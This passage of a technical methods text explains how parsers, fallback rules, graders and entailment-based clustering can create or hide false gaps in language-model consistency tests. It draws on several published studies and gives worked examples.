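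| 1 | Flips any label with a probability of 15% | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of events in treated patients and 1% in untreated ones | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of events in treated patients and 30% in untreated ones | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Annotator 1 makes errors at the same rate whatever the treatment, which shrinks the measured effect. Annotators 2 and 3 make less than half as many mistakes, but their error rates depend on the treatment. Although these two are almost equally accurate, one's mistakes make the drug look much safer than it is, and the other's make it look more dangerous.

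Rates make the result easier to compare with the school question. Under this model, about 50 percent of treated patients and 30 percent of untreated ones have the event, a gap of about 20 points. Annotator 1 would record a gap of about 14 points, annotator 2 about 7.5 and annotator 3 about 27. Yang and Wang chose differences of 24 and 27 points in the miss rates to make the mechanism clear. Rewording one sentence will usually have a smaller effect, but the effects that consistency tests look for are usually smaller too.

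Yang and Wang also state that, in general, a regression on the recorded values is unbiased only if the annotator's errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. An error here is the recorded value minus the true value, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For a comparison of two wordings, the average error only has to be the same under both, because it then cancels when the tester subtracts the rates. In the example of the false gap, the average error was −0.055 under A and +0.001 under B, and the difference between them is the 5.6 points.

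Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies to see whether this happens with real annotators. One was a randomized trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American elementary schools. Trained human raters had scored the pupils' argumentative writing, and the original estimate of the effect on social studies essays was 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays by the same rubric. All eight estimates were positive and significant, but they ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

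Agreement with the human raters did not predict which model would come closest to the original estimate. Scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73) but gave a rather small effect, while scores from Gemma-3-27B had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest effect of any model. All the models' estimates were below the human one. Uniform error would have this result with two categories, but the models may instead have scored the treated pupils' essays too low. A single correlation for all the essays can't distinguish between these explanations.

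The other study concluded that Russian state television tends to credit officials with good economic news. Annotations from some models reproduced this finding, but those from others suggested that the broadcasts were more likely to blame officials for bad news. Both reanalyses kept the same data and statistical code and changed only the annotator.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, had found that earlier models' errors in coding interviews varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. They used 2,407 open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, and the researchers compared these codes with those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2. Estimates based on the models'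 codes could differ greatly from those based on the sociologists' codes. Newer models probably make fewer errors on such material, but the reanalyses by Yang and Wang suggest that high accuracy has not removed the problem.

### Number formats in eleven languages

*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a paper by Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google, shows how large a false gap in scores between languages can be. They gave 11 models the same 250 school mathematics problems, taken from the MGSM benchmark, in English and ten other languages. Translating a question changes it more than paraphrasing does, but either way the answer should stay the same, so a difference in scores seems to reflect how the model handles the language.

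The parser mentioned earlier, from a public benchmark page on Kaggle, caused part of the large gaps initially seen between languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French, although French has plenty of training data. The parser treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it turned the French "2.000" into 2. If a space separated the thousands, it kept only the final "000". It also left Bengali numerals unconverted, so correct answers in them did not match the reference.

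The other part of the cause was the questions. Some translations had changed the problem, for example by turning "every second glass" into "each additional glass" in German. Peter and colleagues corrected the translations and also clarified 22 of the English originals. They wrote a more tolerant parser as well, and they scored each model with every combination of old and new questions and old and new parsers. This makes it possible to separate the two effects:

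| Questions | Parser | GPT-5, French | Gap to English | Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | old | 80.0 | 17.6 | 45.2 | 53.2 |
| original | new | 90.0 | 7.6 | 86.4 | 12.0 |
| corrected | old | 88.0 | 11.6 | 44.0 | 56.0 |
| corrected | new | 98.4 | 1.2 | 91.2 | 8.8 |

For GPT-5 in French, the new parser added about 10 points with either set of questions, and the corrected questions added about 8 with either parser. The parser therefore accounted for more than half of the original 17.6-point gap. It did not change GPT-5's English score, because the old parser already read English numbers correctly.

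For Gemma in Bengali, nearly all of the change came from the parser. Correcting the translated questions seemed to lower the score slightly with the old parser, from 45.2 to 44.0, but raised it from 86.4 to 91.2 with the new one. A researcher who corrected only the translations would have concluded that translation errors did not contribute to the gap.

The new parser changed no model's score in German, Russian, Thai or Chinese. The German result is surprising because German uses the same separators that caused trouble in French. Presumably the models wrote most German answers in a form that the old parser could read. An extractor's errors depend on what each model writes, so the tester can't predict them from the rules of a language alone.

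The errors in French also varied between models. On the original questions, the new parser raised GPT-5's French score by 10.0 points, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 8.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.8, and did not change the score of either DeepSeek model. Peter and colleagues write that the new parser made little difference for Claude 4.5, but in French this is true of Sonnet and not of Haiku.

After both corrections, the largest difference between any two languages was 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.6 for GPT-5. Smaller models still had real gaps, such as Gemma's 8.8-point gap in Bengali. Peter and colleagues do not claim that their new parser would work on other tasks. It can safely treat two zeros after a comma or a full stop as the cents in a price because every answer in MGSM is a whole number.

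### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on wordings. They studied whether the prompt sensitivity reported in many studies came from the models or from the scoring. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Three benchmarks are multiple-choice exams (ARC-Challenge, GPQA and OpenbookQA). The others are NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

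The templates differ in ways that could easily change the form of an answer. In the multiple-choice tasks, some templates label the options with letters and others with numbers. Some prescribe a sentence such as "The answer is [choice]", while others only print "Response:". One NarrativeQA template asks for a reply that is "clipped, clean, and under the radar", and another presents the question as part of a legal deposition.

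Hua and colleagues measured each model's accuracy under each template in two ways. The first was the benchmark's usual method, which they call heuristic evaluation. In the second, a grader received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and was told to ignore any explanation and judge only the final answer. They then examined how much each model's accuracy varied across templates and how well the models' rankings matched from one template to another.

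Under the grader, accuracy varied much less and the rankings agreed more closely. Both changes are what one would expect if the customary scoring had wording-dependent errors. When a scoring rule misses many of one model's correct answers under one template, that model's accuracy drops there and it falls in the ranking, even if its answers are as good as before. Two older models show the size of the effect:

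| Model | Scoring | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | heuristic | 0.371 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | grader | 0.559 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | heuristic | 0.613 | 0.039 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | grader | 0.629 | 0.010 |

A grader could also reduce the variation by being uninformative, since uniform error shrinks every gap. The human check makes this unlikely. Hua and colleagues had three undergraduates, who did not know what the study was about, each mark 600 answers per benchmark as right or wrong, covering 50 questions with all 12 templates. Overall agreement between the grader and the majority of the students was very high, with a kappa of 0.92.

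The results are therefore good evidence that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua and colleagues also suggest that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than people had believed, but several features of the study make this stronger claim less certain.

The customary method on the multiple-choice tasks is log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and does not use a generated response. Replacing it with a grader of written answers changes both what the study measures and how accurately. The model's probabilities may really vary across templates even if its written answers do not.

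SimpleQA had no customary scoring method, so only NarrativeQA and MATH allow a comparison between two ways of scoring written text. The old method for NarrativeQA counts shared words, so "Fifty years" earns half credit when the reference is "50 years". The old method for MATH extracts an answer only if the model has marked it in a particular way. But the MATH templates also vary the worked examples in the prompt, and some templates differ only in those examples. NarrativeQA is therefore the clearest test of how the scoring method affects results when only the wording changes. The grader agreed least with the students on NarrativeQA (kappa 0.67), but the students agreed with each other only slightly more (0.69), so the task itself seems hard to judge.

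The grader could also have a low error rate across all templates but a high one on a single template. Twelve disagreements among 600 answers would be an error rate of 2 percent, but if all twelve were on the same template, its error rate would be 24 percent. Hua and colleagues do not report the grader's errors for each template. Those rates would be imprecise anyway, because each benchmark has only 50 answers per template.

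The students' verdict stayed the same across all 12 templates for only 73 percent of the questions, and for only 52 percent on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. No extractor was involved in these changes, but they don't prove that the templates caused them, because 12 answers give many chances for a random slip. If each answer departed from its question's usual verdict just 2.6 percent of the time, independently of the template, about 27 percent of the questions would still show at least one change. Repeating a single template 12 times would show how often the verdict changes with the wording held fixed.

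Stable accuracy is also compatible with unstable answers, because Hua and colleagues coded the answers by correctness and not by content.

One figure in the preprint is best left unused because it gives Gemma-2 a range of 0.17 across the 12 templates under the grader but a standard deviation of 0.005, and these cannot both be right. Twelve values that span 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.035. If the standard deviation is 0.005, the range can be no more than about 0.024.

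## Answers the parser cannot read

When a parser finds no category in an answer, the scoring program applies its fallback rule. If one wording of a question leads to more unreadable answers than the other, this rule can create a gap in results between the two wordings or hide a real one.

### Four kinds of unreadable answer

Suppose a parser for the school question searches for "yes" or "no" as a separate word. It will fail on:

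- refusals, such as "I don't take sides on school policy"
- hedges, such as "There are good arguments for both start times"
- answers in words that the parser does not know, such as "Absolutely, teenagers need the sleep"
- truncated answers, which reach the tester's length limit before they give a verdict

These answers belong in different categories. "Absolutely" means "yes", so failing to record it is an extraction error. A refusal belongs under "no answer given", so finding neither "yes" nor "no" in it is correct. The category of a hedge depends on the rubric. A truncated answer usually belongs under "no answer given" too, but only because the tester set the length limit too low.

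A rise in unreadable answers can mean that the model has started to refuse, that it has only changed its phrasing, or that its answers have become long enough to be cut off. Truncation is the easiest to check, because most providers' interfaces report whether the model stopped by itself or reached the length limit. To tell refusals from changes in phrasing, a person or a grader has to read the answers.

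### What each fallback rule does to a comparison

Five fallback rules are common:

- Closest match picks the label whose spelling is most similar to the answer.
- Random choice picks any label with equal probability.
- Default class records the same label every time.
- Count as wrong gives the answer no credit. For a question without a reference answer, this amounts to counting it as "not yes".
- Drop removes the answer from the sample.

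Let u be the share of unreadable answers, r the "yes" rate among the readable ones, and f the share of unreadable answers that the fallback rule records as "yes". Then

recorded rate = (1 − u) × r + u × f

If r and f are the same under both wordings, subtracting one recorded rate from the other gives

recorded gap = (u under B − u under A) × (f − r)

Suppose that 5 percent of the answers to wording A of the school question are unreadable and 20 percent of the answers to wording B. The parser makes no mistakes on the others, and 70 percent of those mean "yes" under either wording. For closest match, assume that it records 90 percent of the unreadable answers as "yes". With 2,000 answers per wording, the rules give these results:

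| Fallback rule | "Yes" rate, A | "Yes" rate, B | Gap (points) | Chance of rejecting the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match | 71.0% | 74.0% | +3.0 | 57% |
| Random choice | 69.0% | 66.0% | −3.0 | 53% |
| Default class "yes" | 71.5% | 76.0% | +4.5 | 90% |
| Count as wrong | 66.5% | 56.0% | −10.5 | over 99% |
| Drop | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.0 | 5% |

Whether these results are right depends on what the unreadable answers mean. If they all have a clear meaning, as "Absolutely" does, and 70 percent of them mean "yes", the same share as among the readable answers, then the model is perfectly consistent. In that case, dropping the unreadable answers gives the correct result, and the other four rules create a false gap in one direction or the other.

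If the unreadable answers are all refusals, every number in the table stays the same, but the model refuses four times as often under wording B, and dropping those answers hides the rise completely. If refusals were counted as a separate category, about 73 answers per wording would be enough to detect the rise with 80 percent power.

Dropping unreadable answers can also create a false gap. Suppose every answer commits to one side and 70 percent mean "yes" under both wordings. The model tends to say "yes" plainly and "no" in a roundabout way, so only 40 percent of the unreadable answers mean "yes". After dropping, the "yes" rate is 71.6 percent under A and 77.5 percent under B. The test would reject the true null hypothesis about 98 percent of the time, because dropping removes more "no" answers from B than from A.

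### Eight benchmarks and their fallback rules

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much the fallback rule affects scores. They took the official scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. They ran five open models small enough for a single 16 GB graphics card and scored the same stored outputs under different fallback rules, so differences between the scores could come only from the rules.

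The table lists each benchmark's own rule, the range of unreadable answers across the five models, and the most that the rule raised any model's accuracy compared with counting unreadable answers as wrong:

| Benchmark | Fallback rule | Unreadable answers | Largest effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | closest match | 0–37% | 22.0 |
| PMC-VQA | closest match | 0–61% | 9.7 |
| OmniMedVQA | closest match | 1–39% | 8.3 |
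| MMMU | random choice | 4–27% | 8.7 |
| ScienceQA | random choice | 7–84% | 30.3 |
| POPE | default class "yes" | 0–5% | 2.5 |
| MathVista | closest match, after a language model has extracted the answer | 1–4% | 1.7 |
| MathVision | count as wrong | 54–69% | 0.0 |

The zero for MathVision is guaranteed because its own rule is the baseline for the comparison, so the zero does not show that the parser reads MathVision answers well.

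Apart from ScienceQA, where the cause was different, the effect was largest on MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products. In one example, the model is asked whether a part is defective and replies "The object is a nail." MMAD's closest-match rule has no minimum similarity, so it always selects an option, in this case "Yes" because its letters overlap more with the reply. "Yes" happens to be the reference answer, so the reply counts as correct even though it doesn't answer the question.

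Across all 1,670 MMAD questions, Pixtral-12B had an accuracy of 65.6 percent and Llama-3.2-11B 74.1 percent under the closest-match rule. Counting unreadable answers as wrong lowered these scores to 44.4 and 52.2 percent. The prompt asked for an option letter, but Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The other three models always gave a clean letter, so their scores were the same under both rules.

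Truncation explains few of the unreadable answers. Raising the length limit from 16 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced the share of unreadable answers only from 29 to 27 percent for Pixtral and from 37 to 33 percent for Llama. The effect of the rule shrank somewhat, to 18.3 points for Pixtral and 17.1 for Llama.

ScienceQA's 30.3 points are a special case, which Hasan and Lwowski leave out of their headline figure of 22. The ScienceQA parser accepts only "The answer is X." with a bare letter, but the models usually put the letter in brackets. The scoring program replaced these bracketed answers with random ones, even though they were readable. Of Llama's 507 answers that the parser could not read, 460 had the bracketed form, and none of the 507 was truncated. Accepting both forms and counting the remaining failures as wrong raised Llama's accuracy from 44.8 to 74.3 percent.

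### What human readers found in the unreadable answers

To find out what the models had answered, Hasan and Lwowski drew 130 MMAD answers from Pixtral and Llama, including 110 that the parser could not read and 20 readable controls. Readers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the reference answer or any rule's verdict. They recorded which option the model had committed to, or noted that it had committed to none or contradicted itself.

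Of the two human readers, one was an author of the study and the other did not know its hypothesis. They agreed on 38 of the 40 answers that both labelled (kappa 0.91). Claude Opus 4.8, used as a grader, matched the human label on 127 of 130 answers (kappa 0.956). On 60 answers from PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark with about four options per question, its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.84. Most of those disagreements were about whether a rambling answer contradicted itself or never settled on an answer, which does not affect whether it deserves credit.

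The model had committed to an option in only 23 percent of the 110 unreadable answers, but closest-match scoring marked 72 percent of the 110 correct. Counting all 110 as wrong scored the model too low, because 17 percent gave the right answer in words.

Closest match can also take credit away. The next table counts both kinds of error, using human labels for MMAD and the grader's labels for PMC-VQA:

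| Benchmark and model | Answers checked | Credit without a right answer | Right answer without credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD, Pixtral | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| MMAD, Llama | 65 | 25 | 4 |
| PMC-VQA, Pixtral | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| PMC-VQA, Llama | 48 | 4 | 15 |

PMC-VQA's code applies closest match to every answer, even when the parser has already found a letter. For Llama, it replaced a correctly parsed right answer with a wrong option on 153 of 600 questions. Overall, the code lowered Llama's accuracy by 19 points, although closest match added 2 points as a fallback for answers the parser could not read.

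Ignoring the text and choosing the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability is no more reliable. On OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, this method picked "A" for Llama on 459 of 600 questions, although "A" was correct for only 29 percent of them. Accuracy was 40.3 percent, compared with 56.5 percent under closest match.

Hasan and Lwowski did not reword any prompts, but their figures indicate how large a false gap could be. Pixtral was right on about 63 percent of the MMAD answers that the parser could read. Suppose a rewording made Pixtral always give a letter, and its accuracy on the newly readable answers was also 63 percent. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would make the rewording seem to raise accuracy by 18 points, from 44.4 to about 63 percent. Scoring by closest match would show a drop of only about 3 points, from 65.6 percent, because the share of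 answers it marks correct happens to be close to the model's usual accuracy, even though it labels individual answers badly.

Larger models follow formats better, so a smaller share of their answers is probably unreadable in most tests. But a low share does not prove that the parser is accurate. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had no unreadable answers on MMAD, but its reasoning repeats the list of options, so its score depends on which letter the parser takes. Of the 13 versions of the scoring code that come with MMAD, eleven take the last letter, which gives an accuracy of 78.4 percent, and two take the first, which gives 68.9 percent.

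### A fallback rule that found letters in refusals

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, describe how a fallback rule produced a false result in their data. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labeled A and B, and asked for a single letter. They posed each dilemma 40 times and swapped the labels in half of the runs. A model that chooses by content should change its letter when the labels are swapped. If a model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders, they called the dilemma position-locked.

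The study's first parser had a fallback that accepted any A or B in the response, including in explanations and provider error messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 39 responses to a dilemma about pleasure and discipline. One reply was "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". A rule that takes the first A or B it finds would record this reply as "A" whichever option had that label, so refusals can look like a preference for a letter.

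Won and colleagues then counted a response only if it began with A or B, and dropped the rest. For Haiku, the results changed as follows:

| Haiku | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Responses counted, all dilemmas | 719 | 679 |
| Responses counted, pleasure and discipline | 39 | 13 |
| Pleasure and discipline position-locked | yes | no |
| Position-locked dilemmas in total | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
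| Commitment index | 0.732 | 0.774 |

The commitment index is 0 if a model splits evenly between the two options on every dilemma and 1 if it always chooses the same option.

Under the strict rule, the false position lock disappeared, but a different dilemma became position-locked, so the total stayed at one. The new lock may be due to chance, because Haiku split almost evenly on that dilemma, and Won and colleagues calculate that a model with no preference would appear position-locked on about a third of dilemmas. The strict rule dropped only one response among the seven other models whose raw responses they could recheck, so the incident did not affect their main findings.

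A separate parsing fault distorted the results more, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a commitment index of 0.11, which suggests a model with hardly any preferences. After Won and colleagues collected the responses again by another route, the index was 0.80. They noticed the fault only because they had stored the raw responses along with the parsed letters.

### Parsing failures and matching errors

When a test codes answers by correctness, a model can lose points to matching errors as well as to unreadable answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated the two by comparing the parser's scores with labels from a grader. An unreadable answer that the grader considers correct is a loss from parsing, and the rest of the difference between the two scores comes from matching. Four of their results show how little the unreadable share alone reveals:

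| Model and benchmark | Unreadable answers | Effect of parsing (points) | Effect of matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, MATH | 92.1% | −71.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3 1B, AIME 2024 | 100.0% | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B, MATH | 5.2% | −2.0 | −27.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B, MMLU | 0.1% | 0.0 | −27.9 |

Counting unreadable answers as wrong lowers a model's score only when those answers were right, so this rule penalizes strong models the most. Llama-3 1B lost almost nothing on AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, because it solved only one of them. Qwen-3 32B lost nearly 28 points, although the parser found something in almost every answer.

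One compromise is to keep the parser and send only the answers it cannot read to a model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with a small classifier they had trained to judge correctness. On multiple-choice questions, agreement with the grader's labels rose from 88.8 percent with the parser alone to 90.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent when the classifier judged every answer. The compromise does not correct any matching errors. In a consistency test, the classifier would also judge more of the answers to one wording than to the other, which could make the error rates depend on the wording.

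*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a language model for European languages, compares a parser with human judgement directly. An annotator checked 100 answers from each of three models on each of four benchmarks. On GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, the results were:

| Model | Parser | Graders | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 59.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
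| Gemma-3-27B | 82.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

On GSM8K, the parser put Gemma 25 points ahead of Llama, but the human annotator found a difference of one point. On all four benchmarks, the average of three graders was within two points of the human score. The report attributes the parser's errors to formatting such as bold type and boxes around answers, but it does not measure parsing and matching separately. The parser also reversed the order of Gemma and Qwen on MMLU, but Gemma's lead there was a single answer out of 100, so GSM8K is the more convincing example.

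### Whether to keep "no answer" as a category

Once a reader or a grader has sorted the unreadable answers, those like "Absolutely" can be counted as "yes" or "no". The tester still has to decide whether to keep the refusals and uncommitted hedges as a category or drop them.

Refusals can be dropped on the grounds that they don't show what the model would have answered. A tester who wants to know whether rewording changes the model's position on school hours may not want the result to depend on how often the model declines to answer. Other answers are missing for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. Won and colleagues excluded three responses lost to network timeouts, which seems clearly right. Truncated answers are similar, but the tester should raise the length limit and run both wordings again, because dropping truncated answers removes more from whichever wording leads to longer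 replies.

The case for keeping refusals is that answering under one wording and refusing under the other is itself an inconsistency, and often a more important one than a shift of a few points in the "yes" rate. Won and colleagues found such a change with Claude Opus 4.8. The model refused in 85 of 720 responses when it was sent their dilemmas directly, but in none of 720 when they added general instructions of the kind that developers give to software agents. Dropping the refusals without reporting them would have hidden this effect.

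Keeping the category is usually better because the tester can still calculate the "yes" rate among the remaining answers. In the example where the unreadable answers are refusals, the refusal rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, while the "yes" rate among the other answers stays at 70 percent. Reporting both rates shows that the rewording affects whether the model answers, with no sign that it changes the answers the model does give. If the tester runs a separate test on each rate, a significance threshold of 0.025 per test keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5 percent.

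The second result needs some caution because the two wordings may have lost different kinds of answers. If the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have said "no", the "yes" rate among the remaining answers will rise even though the model is no more likely to say "yes". The tester can't observe what the model would have said instead of refusing, but can calculate how much the result would change if every refusal were counted as "yes" or every refusal as "no".

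The "no answer" category should also contain only responses that a reader would put there. If the tester labels every parsing failure "no answer", a prompt wording that leads the model to say "Absolutely" instead of "Yes" will seem to make it refuse more often.

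## Judging whether two answers mean the same

Testers can't list every possible answer to an open question beforehand. A model asked "What time should secondary schools start in the morning?" may name an hour, a range of hours or a rule such as "an hour after sunrise". Testers therefore build the categories from the answers the model gives. An extractor compares the answers two at a time and groups those that seem to mean the same, and each group, or cluster, becomes a category. A mistake in this step can affect the results more than misreading one "yes" as "no", because it can change the category of many answers at once.

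### Clustering by entailment in both directions

The best-known method comes from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, who wanted to detect when a model is unsure of an answer. If a model answers "Paris" one time and "It's Paris" the next, only the phrasing varies, but if it answers "Paris" and then "Rome", the content does. They treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, and they form clusters as follows:

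1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Start a cluster with the first answer.
3. Pair the next answer with one member of an existing cluster, and put the question in front of both. (After the question, "Paris" can imply "The capital of France is Paris", which it can't do alone.)
4. Run an entailment model on the pair in both directions.
5. If the first text implies the second and the second implies the first, add the answer to that cluster. Otherwise try the next cluster, and start a new one if none fits.
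6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every answer has a cluster.

They then calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. In one of their examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33.

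In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) apply the same rule to trivia, biomedical questions, word problems and biographies. They judge entailment with both specialized entailment models and general-purpose language models. A consistency test can use their clustering step and compare how often answers to each wording of a question fall in each cluster.

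To check the clustering step, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand. The entailment model was right 92.7 percent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 percent on CoQA, whose questions are about a given passage. These are good results, but answers to such questions are usually short. The figures also combine two kinds of mistake, false merges and false splits, which affect a test very differently.

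### Why the method breaks down on longer answers

Two answers imply each other only if neither contains anything that the other lacks. One added detail is enough to block the implication in one direction. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three pairs that the entailment model of Kuhn and colleagues did not match:

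| First answer | Second answer | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells." | "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body." | "in the body" is an added detail |
| "Heating ice will eventually boil after becoming water." | "When ice is heated, it melts into water before boiling." | the steps come in a different order |
| "Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur." | "All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair." | the second answer adds examples |

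The model was wrong about the ice pair, because both answers describe the same sequence of events. On the mammal pair, it may have applied the rule correctly, since "hair or fur" does not strictly imply "hair", but the rule itself is too strict for the purpose. A better entailment model would fix the error on the ice pair but not the overly strict rule.

The same happens with the yes/no question about school hours. "Yes, because teenagers need more sleep" and "Yes, because tired teenagers have more car accidents" are both "yes", but neither implies the other. Clustering by mutual entailment would separate them, so a tester who wants to know only whether the model answers "yes" should use fixed categories instead.

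*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers to the same question, where one answer was much longer than the other. One answer might be "It is Paris." and the other a longer sentence that also names France and calls Paris its capital. On a scale where 1 means full equivalence, the models gave these pairs an average score of 0.29, and 0.27 when one answer was a full sentence and the other only a name. These averages are not error rates, but they suggest that the hand-checks by Kuhn and colleagues would have come out worse on answers of unequal length. A rewording that makes some answers longer could then create new clusters without changing what any answer means, which is a form of wording-dependent error.

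Grewal and colleagues propose replacing entailment with cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the similarity is close to 1 if the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Their three pairs scored 0.974, 0.893 and 0.927. But Hoche and colleagues found that a general-purpose embedding model also gave high scores to answers that contradict each other. When they changed only the key fact in each correct answer, for example from Paris to Madrid, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.91. That is higher than the 0.893 for the ice pair, although the two studies may have used different embedding models. A threshold low enough to accept harmless rephrasing may therefore also accept contradictory answers as equivalent.

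Clustering by entailment can fail completely on answers of several sentences. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models what the United States should do in a fictional crisis over Taiwan. They sampled 20 recommendations at a time, averaging between 50 and 120 tokens depending on the model. They first measured inconsistency as the share of pairs that fell in different clusters, but in preliminary tests this share was so high that they could not distinguish one model or scenario from another.

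Shrivastava and colleagues then relaxed the rule so that two answers matched if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This made no noticeable difference, because most pairs were neutral in both directions. They believe the recommendations rarely meant exactly the same thing, since each combined several measures in its own way. If so, the clusters were correct under the rule but useless for comparing models.

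They switched to a score based on BERTScore, which compares texts by matching their most similar words in context. One minus this score measures how much two texts differ, so no clusters are needed. It averaged 0.08 after replacing words with synonyms, 0.17 after reordering sentences and 0.37 after changing the meaning.

### When matches do not carry over

Sameness of meaning should be transitive, so if X means the same as Y, and Y means the same as Z, then X means the same as Z. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each cluster, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Comparing every pair among 4,000 pooled answers would take about 8 million comparisons, each in two directions. With ten clusters, comparing each answer with one member per cluster takes at most 40,000.

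Strict mutual implication is transitive, but an entailment model's judgements need not be. It might match "around 9:00" with "9:15", and "9:15" with "around 9:30", but not the first with the last. The relaxed rule that Shrivastava and colleagues tried is not transitive even with a perfect judge. Consider three answers to the question about start times:

- X: "At 9 a.m."
- Y: "At 9 a.m. or later."
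- Z: "At 10 a.m."

Suppose two answers count as matching when one implies the other and they don't contradict each other. If answers X and Z each imply answer Y and neither contradicts it, both match Y, even though X and Z contradict each other.

If the first answer in each cluster serves as its representative, the result depends on the order in which the answers arrive:

| Order of arrival | Clusters |
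|---|---|
| X, Y, Z or X, Z, Y | X and Y together, Z alone |
| Z, Y, X or Z, X, Y | Y and Z together, X alone |
| Y, X, Z or Y, Z, X | all three together |

For example, if the answers come in the order X, Y, Z, then Y joins X's cluster, and the program compares Z only with X and puts it in a new cluster. If Y comes first, X and Z both match it and join its cluster. A vague first answer can therefore lead the program to group answers that contradict each other.

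Linking every match removes the dependence on order. Two answers then belong to the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them, however long. X, Y and Z always form one cluster because Y matches both X and Z, so this rule always wrongly groups X with Z.

Similar problems arise even when no language model judges the answers. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule for comparing dates that treats a missing month or day as compatible with any value. The year 2000 then matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. The paper's procedure avoids this problem by comparing each later answer only with the first, without forming clusters. This can show whether a repeated answer agrees with the first, but not how often the model gives each answer under two wordings of a question.

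### False merges and false splits

Linking every match also magnifies false merges. Take two clusters with m and n answers that truly differ in meaning, and let f be the chance that the extractor wrongly matches any one pair across them. A single false match is enough to join the clusters, so if the errors are independent,

probability of joining = 1 − (1 − f)^(m × n)

Two clusters of 20 answers have 400 pairs across them. With a false-match rate of only 1 percent, the probability of joining is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. It grows quickly with the number of answers:

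| Answers in each cluster | False-match rate of 0.1% | False-match rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 33% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Collecting more answers can merge the categories here, although it normally makes a test more sensitive. Pooling both samples for the yes/no question gives 2,800 answers that mean "yes" and 1,200 that mean "no", which form 3.36 million pairs of one "yes" and one "no". To keep the risk of merging the two groups below 5 percent, the false-match rate would have to be below about one in 65 million. If the groups merge, the test can't detect any shift from "yes" to "no".

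Comparing answers with a cluster's representative limits the effect of wrong matches. In the example with two clusters of 20, each answer with the second meaning has a 1 percent chance of wrongly matching the representative of the first cluster. On average, 0.2 answers end up in the wrong cluster, and the two clusters stay separate. However, the result depends on order, as described above.

Assuming that errors are independent is sometimes pessimistic. If an entailment model confuses two particular names, it will probably do so every time they occur, so its false matches may be concentrated in a few pairs of clusters while the others stay separate.

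False splits, by contrast, add categories and inflate the entropy. For the yes/no question, with 70 percent "yes" and 30 percent "no", the entropy is 0.61. If the extractor divides the "yes" answers into two equal clusters because half of them give a reason, the entropy rises to 1.10, although the model's position is no less certain.

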